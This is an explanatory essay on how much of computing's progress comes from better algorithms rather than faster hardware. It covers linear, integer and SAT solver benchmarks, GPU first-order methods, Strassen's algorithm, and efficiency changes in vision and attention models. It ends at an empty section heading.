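Suppose a workshop makes tables and chairs. A table takes 2 hours of sawing and 1 hour of painting and earns €50. A chair takes 1 hour of each and earns €30. The workshop has 100 hours for sawing and 80 for painting. If it makes t tables and c chairs, the problem is to

maximise 50t + 30c, subject to 2t + c ≤ 100, t + c ≤ 80, t ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0

This is a linear program, because it only multiplies the unknowns by fixed numbers and adds the results. On a graph, the permitted plans fill a four-sided area, and at least one corner of that area is always a best plan. The plans at the corners (0, 0), (50, 0), (20, 60) and (0, 80) earn €0, €2,500, €2,800 and €2,400, so the workshop should make 20 tables and 60 chairs.

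A set of prices proves that no plan can do better. If an hour of sawing is worth €20 and an hour of painting €10, the hours in a table are worth €50 and those in a chair €30, exactly what each earns. So no plan can earn more than the total value of the available hours, which is 100 × €20 + 80 × €10 = €2,800. Finding these prices is called the dual problem, and solvers usually work on it and the original problem together.

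A brute-force program would check every corner. With 50 products and 50 limits on resources, there are 100 boundaries, because the quantity of each product also has to be at least zero. Each corner lies on 50 of these boundaries, so the program would have about 10²⁹ combinations to check.

The simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner. In the workshop example, it can go from (0, 0) to (50, 0) and then to (20, 60), where it stops because the only other neighbour earns less. Bixby (2012) reports in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that an early problem with 21 constraints and 77 variables took 120 person-days to solve by hand.

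Interior-point methods, which became practical after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the middle of the permitted area. They need far fewer steps than the simplex method, but each step requires solving a large system of equations. Most solvers then run crossover, a procedure much like the simplex method that moves the answer to an exact corner.

Integer programming also requires some of the unknowns to be whole numbers because, for example, an airline can't assign half an aircraft to a flight. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of determining whether some combination of true and false values can make a logical formula true. Engineers use it to check chip designs.

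### The 43-million-fold example

The best-known figures on solver progress come from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST). It cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to this 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms contributed a factor of roughly 43,000.

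The 82-year solving time was calculated, not measured. Slides from the solver company Gurobi (2017) describe what appears to be the same model, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On one machine, the 1997 version of the CPLEX solver took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The 2003 version was 43,500 times faster than the oldest version, which would therefore have needed about 30 days on that machine. On a 1988 computer a thousand times slower, the oldest version would have needed about 82 years.

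The speedup on this model was much larger than on most. Bixby measured CPLEX on a set of linear programs and found that between 1988 and 2004 algorithms made it about 3,300 times faster and machines made it about 1,600 times faster. For each model he counted whichever was fastest, an interior-point algorithm or one of two versions of the simplex method. The typical gain from software was twice the gain from hardware, but about a thirteenth of the software gain in Grötschel's example.

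Bixby recalls that before this period, people in the field thought the simplex method was unlikely to get much better. Karmarkar's work revived interest in linear programming, and programmers then improved the simplex method too. They got much better at handling models in which most of the numbers are zero, and they began using the "dual" simplex method, which works with the prices attached to the constraints, on problems of every kind.

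Bixby co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, so he was measuring products he had helped to sell. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) raises the same concern about a 21-year comparison of the two solvers, because the person who designed it ran Gurobi and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. It also points out that such tests stop a solver after a maximum time, which understates progress by hiding how slow the older versions were.

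### Koch's comparison from 2001 to 2020

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made a more independent measurement in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, although one of them worked for a solver company. They compared the best solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020, using the fastest available program for each problem.

| Source of speed-up | Linear programming | Integer programming |
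|---|---|---|
| Hardware | about 20 times | about 20 times |
| Algorithms | about 9 times | about 50 times |
| Both together | about 180 times | about 1,000 times |

The hardware figure comes from running the same old software on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel processor. A 20-fold gain in two decades is only one doubling every four to five years. Computing per dollar grew much faster, but a large part of that growth came from extra processor cores, which old programs can't use. The new solvers could use up to eight threads, so the figures for algorithms include some benefit from multi-core chips.

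The gains in integer programming came mostly from searching less. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the linear program. If the answer includes 2.5 aircraft, it creates two subproblems, one with at most 2 aircraft and one with at least 3, and repeats the process on each. It drops any subproblem that can't beat the best whole-number plan so far. Newer solvers add constraints that rule out fractional answers early, and they find good plans sooner, so they can drop more subproblems. On one problem, an old solver on the old machine examined 28,354 subproblems in 32 hours, while a new solver on the new machine examined one and took less than 3 seconds.

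The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. Even on a modern computer, the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in the main collection, and the new ones typically solved those 149 in under two minutes. Faster hardware would have helped with few of them, since giving the old solvers 12 times as much computing, by running them for 24 hours instead of 2, let them solve only 14 more problems across all the tests.

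The measured speed-up can depend heavily on how researchers count failures. Koch and colleagues show that if they had treated each failure as a run that ended at the time limit, their speed-up would have been 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit would have given 8,125. The choice of problems also favours new programs, because people tend to submit problems that gave an existing solver trouble, and developers tune new versions on the public collections.

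These choices help explain why published figures differ so much. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites an estimate that integer programming software became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, not counting hardware improvements. That period includes the 1990s, when progress was especially fast. Such estimates also usually multiply the speedups of successive versions, each measured on problems that were hard at the time, so the total may differ from the speedup on any fixed set of problems.

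Commercial rivalry has made such choices contentious. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019, updated March 2026) recounts a dispute at a 2018 conference. Gurobi claimed its solver was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX, based on 99 of the 240 problems in a benchmark. It apologised on the last day, but its two main competitors withdrew from Mittelmann's independent tests, and he then left out Gurobi's results too.

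### New SAT solvers on old computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one, rather than estimating separate factors for algorithms and hardware. The new solvers, from 2016 and 2019, ran on a computer from 1999. The old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, ran on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many each one solved.

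| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers averaged 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

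The other half of the table shows that the two kinds of progress reinforced each other. On the new computer, the old solvers solved an average of 27 more problems than on the old one, while the new solvers solved 97 more. Grasp gained only three problems from 20 years of hardware progress. MapleSAT, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one, probably because its developers had tuned it for modern machines. Any division of the total gain between hardware and software is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

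The near tie also depends on the test set. The researchers rejected one early collection because it was too easy for modern solvers, and rejected recent competition problems because many were too large for the old computer. They chose a set of intermediate difficulty, which made a close result more likely. Developers had also used that set to tune solvers, which may have helped the new ones. All the programs ran on a single core, so the experiment does not measure what modern machines gain from working in parallel. The number of solved problems also does not show how many times faster a solver became.

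### Beyond optimisation

Linear and integer programming could be unusual. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that integer programming attracted attention because it had already improved so much, and that other optimisation problems have a less consistent record. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) studied integer programming, SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring and some kinds of machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, though the data were often noisy.

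The broadest survey is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* by Sherry and Thompson (2021). They objected that the president's advisers had generalised from linear solvers alone. Using 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers, they identified 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. For each family, they calculated how much the number of steps had fallen since the first known method, and compared the yearly rate of improvement with that of processors.

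| Size of the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

The gains rise with problem size because an algorithm whose work grows more slowly saves more computation on larger problems. Families varied widely around the average. Just under half hardly improved, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a new method replaced one whose work grew exponentially.

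Some algorithm families stopped improving because they had reached their limit. The one-pass program for finding the run of numbers with the largest sum dates from 1982. No later method can have a running time that grows more slowly with the length of the list, because any program has to read the whole list.

Sherry and Thompson counted only improvements in how fast worst-case work grows with problem size, so their survey misses most of the progress in solvers. The simplex method can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems, and the changes that made it thousands of times faster in practice did not alter that. The survey also leaves out approximate methods and gains from spreading the same work over many processors or a graphics chip. Leaving out these parallel gains has become more important for linear programming.

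### First-order methods and graphics chips

Koch and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no leading solver used graphics chips as of 2020. The simplex method is poorly suited to these chips because it may need millions of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Interior-point methods run well on several cores, but they depend on complicated calculations with matrices that are mostly zeros.

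A method called the primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG) needs only simple operations. *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025) credits it to Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock, in 2011. It is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only the slope of the problem at the current point to decide where to go next. It keeps a plan and a set of prices and adjusts them in turn:

1. **Adjust the plan.** For each product, subtract the value of its hours at current prices from what it earns. Multiply the result by a step size and add it to the planned quantity.
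2. **Adjust the prices.** Take twice the new plan minus the old one. For each resource, subtract the available hours from the hours this combination would use. Multiply the result by a second step size and add it to the price.

Any quantity or price that would fall below zero is set to zero. The workshop example starts with no production, prices of zero, and step sizes of 1 and 0.1. The first plan is 50 tables and 30 chairs. Twice that plan would use 260 hours of sawing and 160 of painting, which exceeds the available hours by 160 and 80, so the prices rise to €16 and €8 an hour. A table still earns €10 more than the €40 its hours are now worth, so the next plan has 60 tables. After that round, the prices are high enough that the plan starts to shrink.

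The plan then circles around the best one and takes roughly 500 steps to stay within one table and one chair of it, whereas the simplex method needed two moves. But each of these steps needs only two matrix-vector multiplications and a few additions. Thousands of rows can be multiplied at the same time, which graphics chips do well. The solver also doesn't have to store the large intermediate matrices that interior-point methods create.

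According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), specialists traditionally thought first-order methods too inaccurate for general use. Starting in 2021, David Applegate and colleagues changed that view with PDLP, a solver that refines the basic method by simplifying the problem first, rescaling the constraints so that none dominates, and adjusting the step sizes as it runs.

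It also restarts from an average of earlier points. In the workshop example, one circle takes about 50 steps, and the average of its points is close to the centre. Restarting from that average leaves about a twentieth of the original error, compared with about two thirds after 50 ordinary steps. After two circles, the plan is within one table and one chair of the best, so restarting cuts the number of steps needed from 500 to about 100. A more recent solver, *cuPDLPx* (2025), uses a variant that also pulls each new point back towards the starting point, by an amount that shrinks over time. The simple method needed new mathematics as well as graphics chips to become competitive.

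### How the new solvers compare

In his March 2026 update, Mittelmann reports tests on 65 linear programs. The solvers had to find a nearly optimal solution and matching dual values, but not an exact vertex of the feasible region. The average is a geometric mean, adjusted to limit the influence of very easy problems.

| Solver | Hardware | Average time (seconds) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
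| COPT | Intel processor | 25.3 | 65 |
| MOSEK | Intel processor | 83.3 | 59 |
| PDLP | Intel processor | 421 | 50 |
| COPT | Nvidia H100 | 21.2 | 64 |
| cuOpt | Nvidia H100 | 22.4 | 62 |
| cuPDLPx | Nvidia H100 | 41.1 | 61 |

The best graphics-chip solver was only slightly faster than the best conventional one and solved one problem fewer. The first-order method was far behind on an ordinary processor. COPT's average fell to 15.1 seconds on Nvidia's newer B200 chip. COPT and cuOpt also offer other algorithms, so their results may not come from first-order methods alone. The slides don't state how accurate the answers had to be.

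The size of the lead can depend heavily on the accuracy required. *H-PDLP* (October 2026) introduced another first-order solver, which its developers tested against Gurobi on 49 of Mittelmann's problems. In the faster of two test settings, the new solver averaged 6.7 seconds with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand and 22.3 seconds with one part in a hundred million. Gurobi's interior-point method averaged 50.4 seconds and its dual simplex method 485. The stricter tolerance cut the new solver's lead over the interior-point method from 7.5-fold to about 2.3-fold and left two problems unsolved.

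*Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (Rothberg, 2026) reports less favourable results. Rothberg, who works at Gurobi, had a language model write programs that generate realistic planning problems in six industries, then solved the problems with Gurobi's own versions of each method. On the largest problems, PDHG on a graphics chip beat the interior-point method on a 64-core processor in two industries, lost in one and roughly tied in three. The loss was in assigning aircraft to flights, where PDHG had solved only 16 of 100 problems in a separate test on ordinary processors. Rothberg is confident that the problems' structure was realistic, but less confident about their made-up data.

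PDHG's answers were also much less precise. Rothberg cites an earlier test in which the largest constraint violation was typically about 10⁻¹⁰ for the simplex method, 10⁻⁸ for interior-point methods and 10⁻⁴ for PDHG. An error of 10⁻⁴ hardly matters to a workshop planning how many chairs to make, but it may matter to a user who needs the constraints to hold almost exactly.

PDHG's advantage should grow with problem size, at least in some industries. Rothberg fitted running time as a power of problem size. For production planning, the exponent was about 1.05 for PDHG and 1.67 for the interior-point method, so a problem ten times larger takes about 11 times as long with PDHG and 47 times as long with the other method. For power generation, there was no clear difference.

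Crossover could cancel this advantage for users who need an exact corner. It can't make much use of a graphics chip, and it can take much longer when it starts from an imprecise answer. Its running time also grew faster than PDHG's in every industry where Rothberg could measure both. When he required a corner, the interior-point method was clearly faster in two industries and PDHG in one.

Integer programming solvers depend on corner solutions because they solve a long series of similar linear programs, and the simplex method can start each one from the corner that solved the previous one. Mittelmann also reports a test of how quickly solvers find good whole-number solutions to 233 problems. Nvidia's cuOpt, running on an H100, found valid solutions to 225 problems but proved only 57 of them optimal. A typical commercial solver found valid solutions to 227 and proved 180 optimal, and its score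 for finding good solutions quickly was about five times better.

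## Dense operations and specialised structure in neural networks

First-order solvers became more competitive because graphics chips can do most of the solvers' work as matrix multiplication. Neural networks depend on this operation even more. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of learned weights, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a large network. These multiplications are usually dense, meaning the chip processes every entry in a fixed, regular pattern. Researchers have often tried to reduce the arithmetic by skipping entries, sharing them or rearranging the sums. Some of these methods became standard, but many that reduced the arithmetic made the network little or no faster.

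### Strassen's seven multiplications

Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to use fewer. His method divides each matrix into four blocks, so that matrix A has the blocks A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁ and A₂₂. The ordinary method then needs 8 block multiplications and 4 block additions. Pogue and Nicolici (2025), in *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures*, count 7 multiplications and 18 additions for Strassen's. For example, the two methods compute the top right block of the answer like this:

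A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

Each side has two multiplications, but both products on the right also help to build another block of the answer, and this sharing reduces the total from eight multiplications to seven. A program can compute each of those seven products the same way. Every level removes an eighth of the remaining multiplications, and with enough levels the work grows as n^2.81. Later methods grow as slowly as about n^2.37, but they are galactic algorithms, which are faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice.

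Strassen's method needs fewer operations than standard matrix multiplication for n × n matrices from n = 16. Pogue and Nicolici list earlier programs for ordinary processors and graphics chips that became faster only at sizes between 896 and 20,000. Huang, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS*, attribute the problem more to moving data than to the extra additions. A simple program stores ten block sums and seven block products, each a quarter the size of a full matrix, which adds 4.25 matrices of data to the two inputs and the result. Huang and colleagues avoided the extra storage by doing the additions while copying blocks into fast memory, a step ordinary libraries already perform. On one processor core, this lowered the size at which Strassen's method becomes faster from about 2,000 to 500.

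Graphics chips do arithmetic so quickly that memory matters even more. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for when methods like Strassen's save time. For n × n matrices, one level of Strassen saves n³/4 operations, but the chip has to move about 6.5n² numbers to combine the blocks. The method is faster only if n is more than 26 times the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to move one number.

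The table applies this condition to three Nvidia chips, using their peak speeds for 16-bit numbers. The last column gives the speeds that Xie, Xie and colleagues measured with 8-bit numbers in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* (2026). The ratio of arithmetic to memory speed is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Operations per number moved | Strassen wins above n ≈ | Measured against the ordinary method |
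|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 74 | 1,900 | As fast or faster |
| H200 | 412 | 10,700 | 10 to 15% slower |
| H100 | 590 | 15,400 | 11 to 21% slower |

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia slowed down for sale in China. It has little arithmetic power relative to its memory speed, so a method that does less arithmetic but uses more memory suits it.

With careful programming, these gains can be achieved in practice. FalconGEMM picks a scheme for each matrix shape and falls back to the ordinary method where none would help. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it was on average 8 to 18% faster than standard libraries on two graphics chips and three ordinary processors. It processed the prompts of large AI models 11 to 18% faster, equal to about four to six months of hardware progress. When a model writes one word at a time for one user, the matrices are too thin for these schemes to help. FalconGEMM also uses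 schemes that DeepMind's program AlphaTensor discovered, although *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm Is Still Faster* (2023) had found that they had no practical advantage over Strassen's original scheme.

### Rounding error

Strassen's method can also lose accuracy in small entries. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 1.23 and B₂₂ = 1,000. The ordinary method gives 1 × 1.23 + 0 × 1,000 = 1.23. Strassen's method first computes 1.23 − 1,000 = −998.77, which rounds to −999, and then adds 1,000 to get 1. The error of 0.23 is small compared with the largest number in the matrix, but it is 19% of the correct answer.

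The ordinary method of matrix multiplication guarantees that the error in each entry of the result is small relative to the numbers used to compute that entry. Strassen's algorithm guarantees only that errors are small relative to the largest entries in the input matrices. *Fast matrix multiplication is stable* recounts Miller's proof that the stricter guarantee requires at least n³ operations, so no faster method can provide it.

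The weaker accuracy guarantee of Strassen's algorithm is often good enough. *Communication-Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Strassen's Matrix Multiplication* (2012) points out that rescaling the rows and columns first narrows the gap with standard multiplication, and that many larger computations that use matrix multiplication are no more accurate than Strassen's algorithm. But *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (2018) reports that accuracy gets worse with each level of recursion, especially beyond two. Stopping at two levels limits the saving in multiplications to 23%.

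AI models tolerate rounding better than most scientific programs, but they now also use numbers with very few bits. Xie and colleagues predict that, with 8-bit numbers, Strassen's method typically produces twice the error of the ordinary method. They prove that, under their error model, no exact method with seven multiplications can get below 5/3 of the ordinary method's error. Their best version removed 55% of the extra prediction error that classic Strassen caused in one language model with about 70 billion parameters, but only 10% in another.

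A library has to work for any matrix shape, chip and accuracy requirement, so the ordinary method of matrix multiplication remains the sensible default. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) describes a program that builds each high-precision product from several low-precision ones, which AI chips compute quickly. This brute-force program met the strictest accuracy grade on random matrices, while a simple Strassen program did not.

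### From hand-designed features to AlexNet

Until 2012, the best image recognition programs relied on hand-designed features. SIFT, the best known, divides a small patch of an image into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. Another hand-designed step summarised thousands of patches, and a fairly simple learning algorithm then chose a label.

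ImageNet, an annual competition that began in 2010, let researchers compare programs on the same data. Each program learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and it made an error when its top five guesses did not include the correct category. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate as 28.2% in 2010. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the runner-up that year summarised its features with Fisher vectors, a hand-designed method, and had an error rate of 26.2%.

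*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and multiplies it by the pixels underneath at each position. One 3 × 3 filter has nine weights for each colour channel. A layer that connected every pixel of a 224 × 224 image to every point of an equally large output would need 2.5 billion weights. Using the same nine weights everywhere builds in the assumption that an edge or an eye looks the same wherever it appears.

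Hooker notes that researchers had trained convolutional networks by 1989. AlexNet had far more labelled images, and it trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for gamers. It also used newer ideas, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the examples. By 2015, much deeper networks had cut the error to 3.57%, below a trained person's 5% or so, and by 2017 it was 2.25%. The deeper networks needed a further invention, shortcut connections between layers, because very deep networks had been hard to train without them.

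### Vision transformers and the amount of data

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed most of convolution's built-in assumptions. Their vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224-pixel image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and treats them like words in a sentence. The network has to use its training examples to learn which squares lie next to each other and which are worth comparing.

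Vision transformers have less built-in structure for processing images than convolutional networks, which is a disadvantage when there is little training data. In "An Image is Worth 16x16 Words", a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. The paper's largest model, trained on about 300 million images from a private Google collection, reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for the best convolutional network tested, and took about a quarter of the computing to train.

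Later work weakened both halves of this result. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a vision transformer well on ImageNet's 1.2 million images alone. They cropped, distorted and blended the images to add variety, and raised the accuracy of a mid-sized model from 77.9% to 83.1%. In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues gave an older convolutional network the training methods and some of the design features of transformers, which made it slightly more accurate than a comparable transformer. The following year, Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and these networks matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute.

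The crossover that Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured partly reflected differences in training methods, as was also the case in neural translation, where researchers later found better settings. At the largest scale, convolution's assumptions neither helped much nor did obvious harm.

### Is convolution human knowledge?

Sutton writes that vision researchers have discarded SIFT and similar features, and that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". A week after his essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that convolution is itself a human insight. People designed it so that the network would not have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. Learning this from examples, he argued, would require "many orders of magnitude" more computation.

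Brooks also wanted more built-in knowledge. A network for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign, a mistake people avoid because they know stop signs are red. He rejected larger training sets as a fix because people have to collect and label the data, which he saw as another way of putting knowledge in. He thought a fair comparison had to count a method's total cost, including this labour and the electricity.

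The vision transformer, which leaves out convolution, has since provided a rough test of Brooks's estimate. It needed perhaps ten times as much data in the first experiments, but the increase was much smaller once training improved. Brooks was right that leaving out convolution makes training more demanding, but he overestimated by how much. His point about labour has held up better, because Touvron's cropping and distorting of images also teaches the network that an object stays the same when it moves.

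Physicists have a stronger case for built-in structure. Nielsen quotes the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory (the simulation of particles on a grid) are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become tractable once researchers build in the symmetries. Molecules have symmetries too, since rotating a molecule does not change its energy. At a resolution of ten degrees there are about 15,000 orientations, and a network without this symmetry has to learn that they all have the same energy. In 2022, Simon Batzner and colleagues reported that a network with built-in rotational symmetry outperformed earlier models of molecular forces while using up to a thousand times less training data.

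The usual reply is that such structure should be general and easy to scale. One commenter on Brooks's post wrote that the knowledge should rule out wrong answers without ruling out right ones. An exact symmetry does this, whereas SIFT's 128 numbers discard information that a later step may need. Ease of scaling is harder to judge, because symmetric networks often need special operations that run slowly on graphics chips. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 program for predicting protein shapes, had rotational symmetry built into part of its network. Its 2024 successor dropped the built-in symmetry and learned from randomly rotated examples.

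Johann Brehmer and colleagues tested the trade-off in 2024 on simulations of colliding objects. With enough training time, an ordinary transformer given rotated examples needed no more data than one with the symmetry built into its design. But for the same number of operations, the symmetric network performed better at every budget they tried. This suggests that building in exact symmetries remains useful at scale, provided that the chip can run the symmetric layers about as efficiently as ordinary ones.

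### Why transformers train faster than recurrent networks

Before transformers, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running memory. The most successful type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. In simplified form, it updates its memory c at each word t by the rule

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here g is new information, i sets how much of it to store, and f sets how much of the old memory to keep. If the old memory is 2, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and g is 1, the new memory is 2.3. The network computes f, i and g from the current word and from its own output at the previous word. It therefore can't begin word 100 until it has finished word 99, and a text of 8,192 words takes 8,192 steps in sequence. A graphics chip can process many texts at once, but within each text most of its units have to wait.

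The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, processes each word using the earlier words directly, without a running memory. During training the whole text is already known, so the chip can predict the second word from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all at the same time. A mask hides the later words from each prediction. The calculation becomes a few large matrix multiplications per layer. The next section covers how much compute this saved. The advantage applies only to training and to reading a prompt, because a transformer still writes one word at a time.

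### Attention and its cost

The transformer compares tokens (words or parts of words) through an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value is passed to the first.

1. **Scores.** The network multiplies a token's query by the key of every token it may look at, number by number, and adds up the results.
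2. **Weights.** It scales the scores and turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, using the exponential function. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. **Output.** It averages the values with these weights.

Attention is a brute-force method because it compares every token with every other, without using rules about grammar or distance. Each comparison produces a score, and the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. Each layer runs many copies of attention in parallel, called heads. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each head produces 8,192² scores, or about 67 million, which take up 134 megabytes at two bytes per score.

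Around 2020, researchers published many approximations of attention that need less computation. Reformer sorts tokens into groups with similar queries and keys and computes scores only within each group. Linformer compresses the keys and values into a fixed number of summaries. With 256 summaries, a text of 8,192 tokens needs about 2 million scores per head, 32 times fewer than full attention. Performer estimates the attention weights from random samples, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The estimates are noisy, as in other Monte Carlo methods.

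None of the three became standard in large language models. One reason is that attention was a small part of the total work. In a typical transformer, it takes a share of about n/(n + 6d) of the arithmetic, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the list that represents each token. For d = 4,096:

| Tokens | Attention's share of the arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8% |
| 8,192 | 25% |
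| 131,072 | 84% |

Many language models of that time processed sequences of about 2,000 tokens. At that length, even a replacement for attention that required no computation would have reduced their total arithmetic by only 8%, and approximations of attention made the models somewhat worse. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared designs at several sizes and found that increasing model size improved Performer, which uses one of these approximations, much less than it improved the ordinary transformer.

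### FlashAttention

The other reason was that exact attention became much faster. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford observed that most of the chip's time on attention went to moving scores rather than computing them. A simple program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, then writes the weights and reads them back too. For 8,192 tokens, each of these four transfers moves 134 megabytes per head. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the transfers would together take about 360 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 110 microseconds for keys with 128 numbers each.

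FlashAttention gives the same answer as standard attention without storing the full table of scores. It loads a block of queries into the small, fast memory on the chip, then goes through the keys and values one block at a time. For each query it keeps only the largest score so far, the running total of the weights and the weighted sum of the values. When a larger score turns up, it rescales both totals. At the end it divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights and writes out the result. Training needs the scores a second time, so the program recomputes them.

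In a test with the language model GPT-2, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard program (75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion), but it moved only 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. This 5.7-fold speedup equals about five years of hardware progress. The approximations of 2020 had reduced the number of operations, but data movement was the main limit on speed. They still became faster than FlashAttention on long texts, in some cases from about 1,000 tokens, but most developers preferred exact answers once those could be computed quickly enough.

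FlashAttention combines brute force with detailed human knowledge of the chip rather than of language. It needs revision when chips change. The second version, from 2023, reached only about 35% of the peak speed of Nvidia's newer H100, and a third version raised that to 75% in 2024.

### Sparse and linear attention designed for the chip

By 2025, models were reading 100,000 tokens or more, and most of the computation went to attention, which grows with the square of the text's length. In February that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek published Native Sparse Attention. It gives each token a summary of the whole text, made from overlapping blocks, and the full details of the 16 blocks that look most relevant and of the latest 512 tokens. For a text of 65,536 tokens, the chip has to load the equivalent of about 5,632 tokens for each new one: 4,096 for the summary, 1,024 for the selected blocks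 and 512 for the latest tokens. Full attention loads 11.6 times as many.

DeepSeek's sparse attention method selects whole blocks of neighbouring tokens because chips load neighbouring data efficiently. On long texts, DeepSeek measured a ninefold speed-up in reading text and a sixfold speed-up in the backward pass of training. It also trained two otherwise similar models with 27 billion parameters, and the sparse one scored slightly higher on average on both general and long-text tests. That model was trained with sparsity from the start, whereas earlier methods often added it to a finished model.

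DeepSeek put a related method into a public model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025. A small, low-precision scorer rates every earlier token, and full attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The scorer's work is still quadratic, so the method still relies on brute force, but with less computation per token checked. The model scored about the same as its predecessor, slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others, and DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half.

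Linear attention returns to a running memory like the LSTM's. The memory has a fixed size, for example 128 × 128 numbers per head, however long the text is. Unlike in the LSTM, f and i depend only on the current token. The chip can therefore use dense matrix multiplications to compute the combined effect of a whole chunk of tokens without first computing what the memory contained at the start of the chunk.

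Linear layers have a fixed memory, which inevitably loses some information, so most developers combine them with full-attention layers. In October 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, which has three linear layers for each layer of full attention. On a test with texts of 128,000 tokens, it scored 84.3, compared with 81.3 for a full-attention model that had the same training, and ran about four times as fast. At a million tokens, it generated text up to six times as fast. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, released from February 2026, use a similar three-to-one mixture.

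MiniMax, by contrast, used mostly linear attention in a large model in January 2025 but returned to full attention in every layer of its M2 model that October. The company said the earlier design had looked fine on standard tests, but weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared only at larger scale. Most of these comparisons come from the companies that built the models, so the quality of mixed designs on hard tasks is less certain than their speed.

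### The hardware lottery

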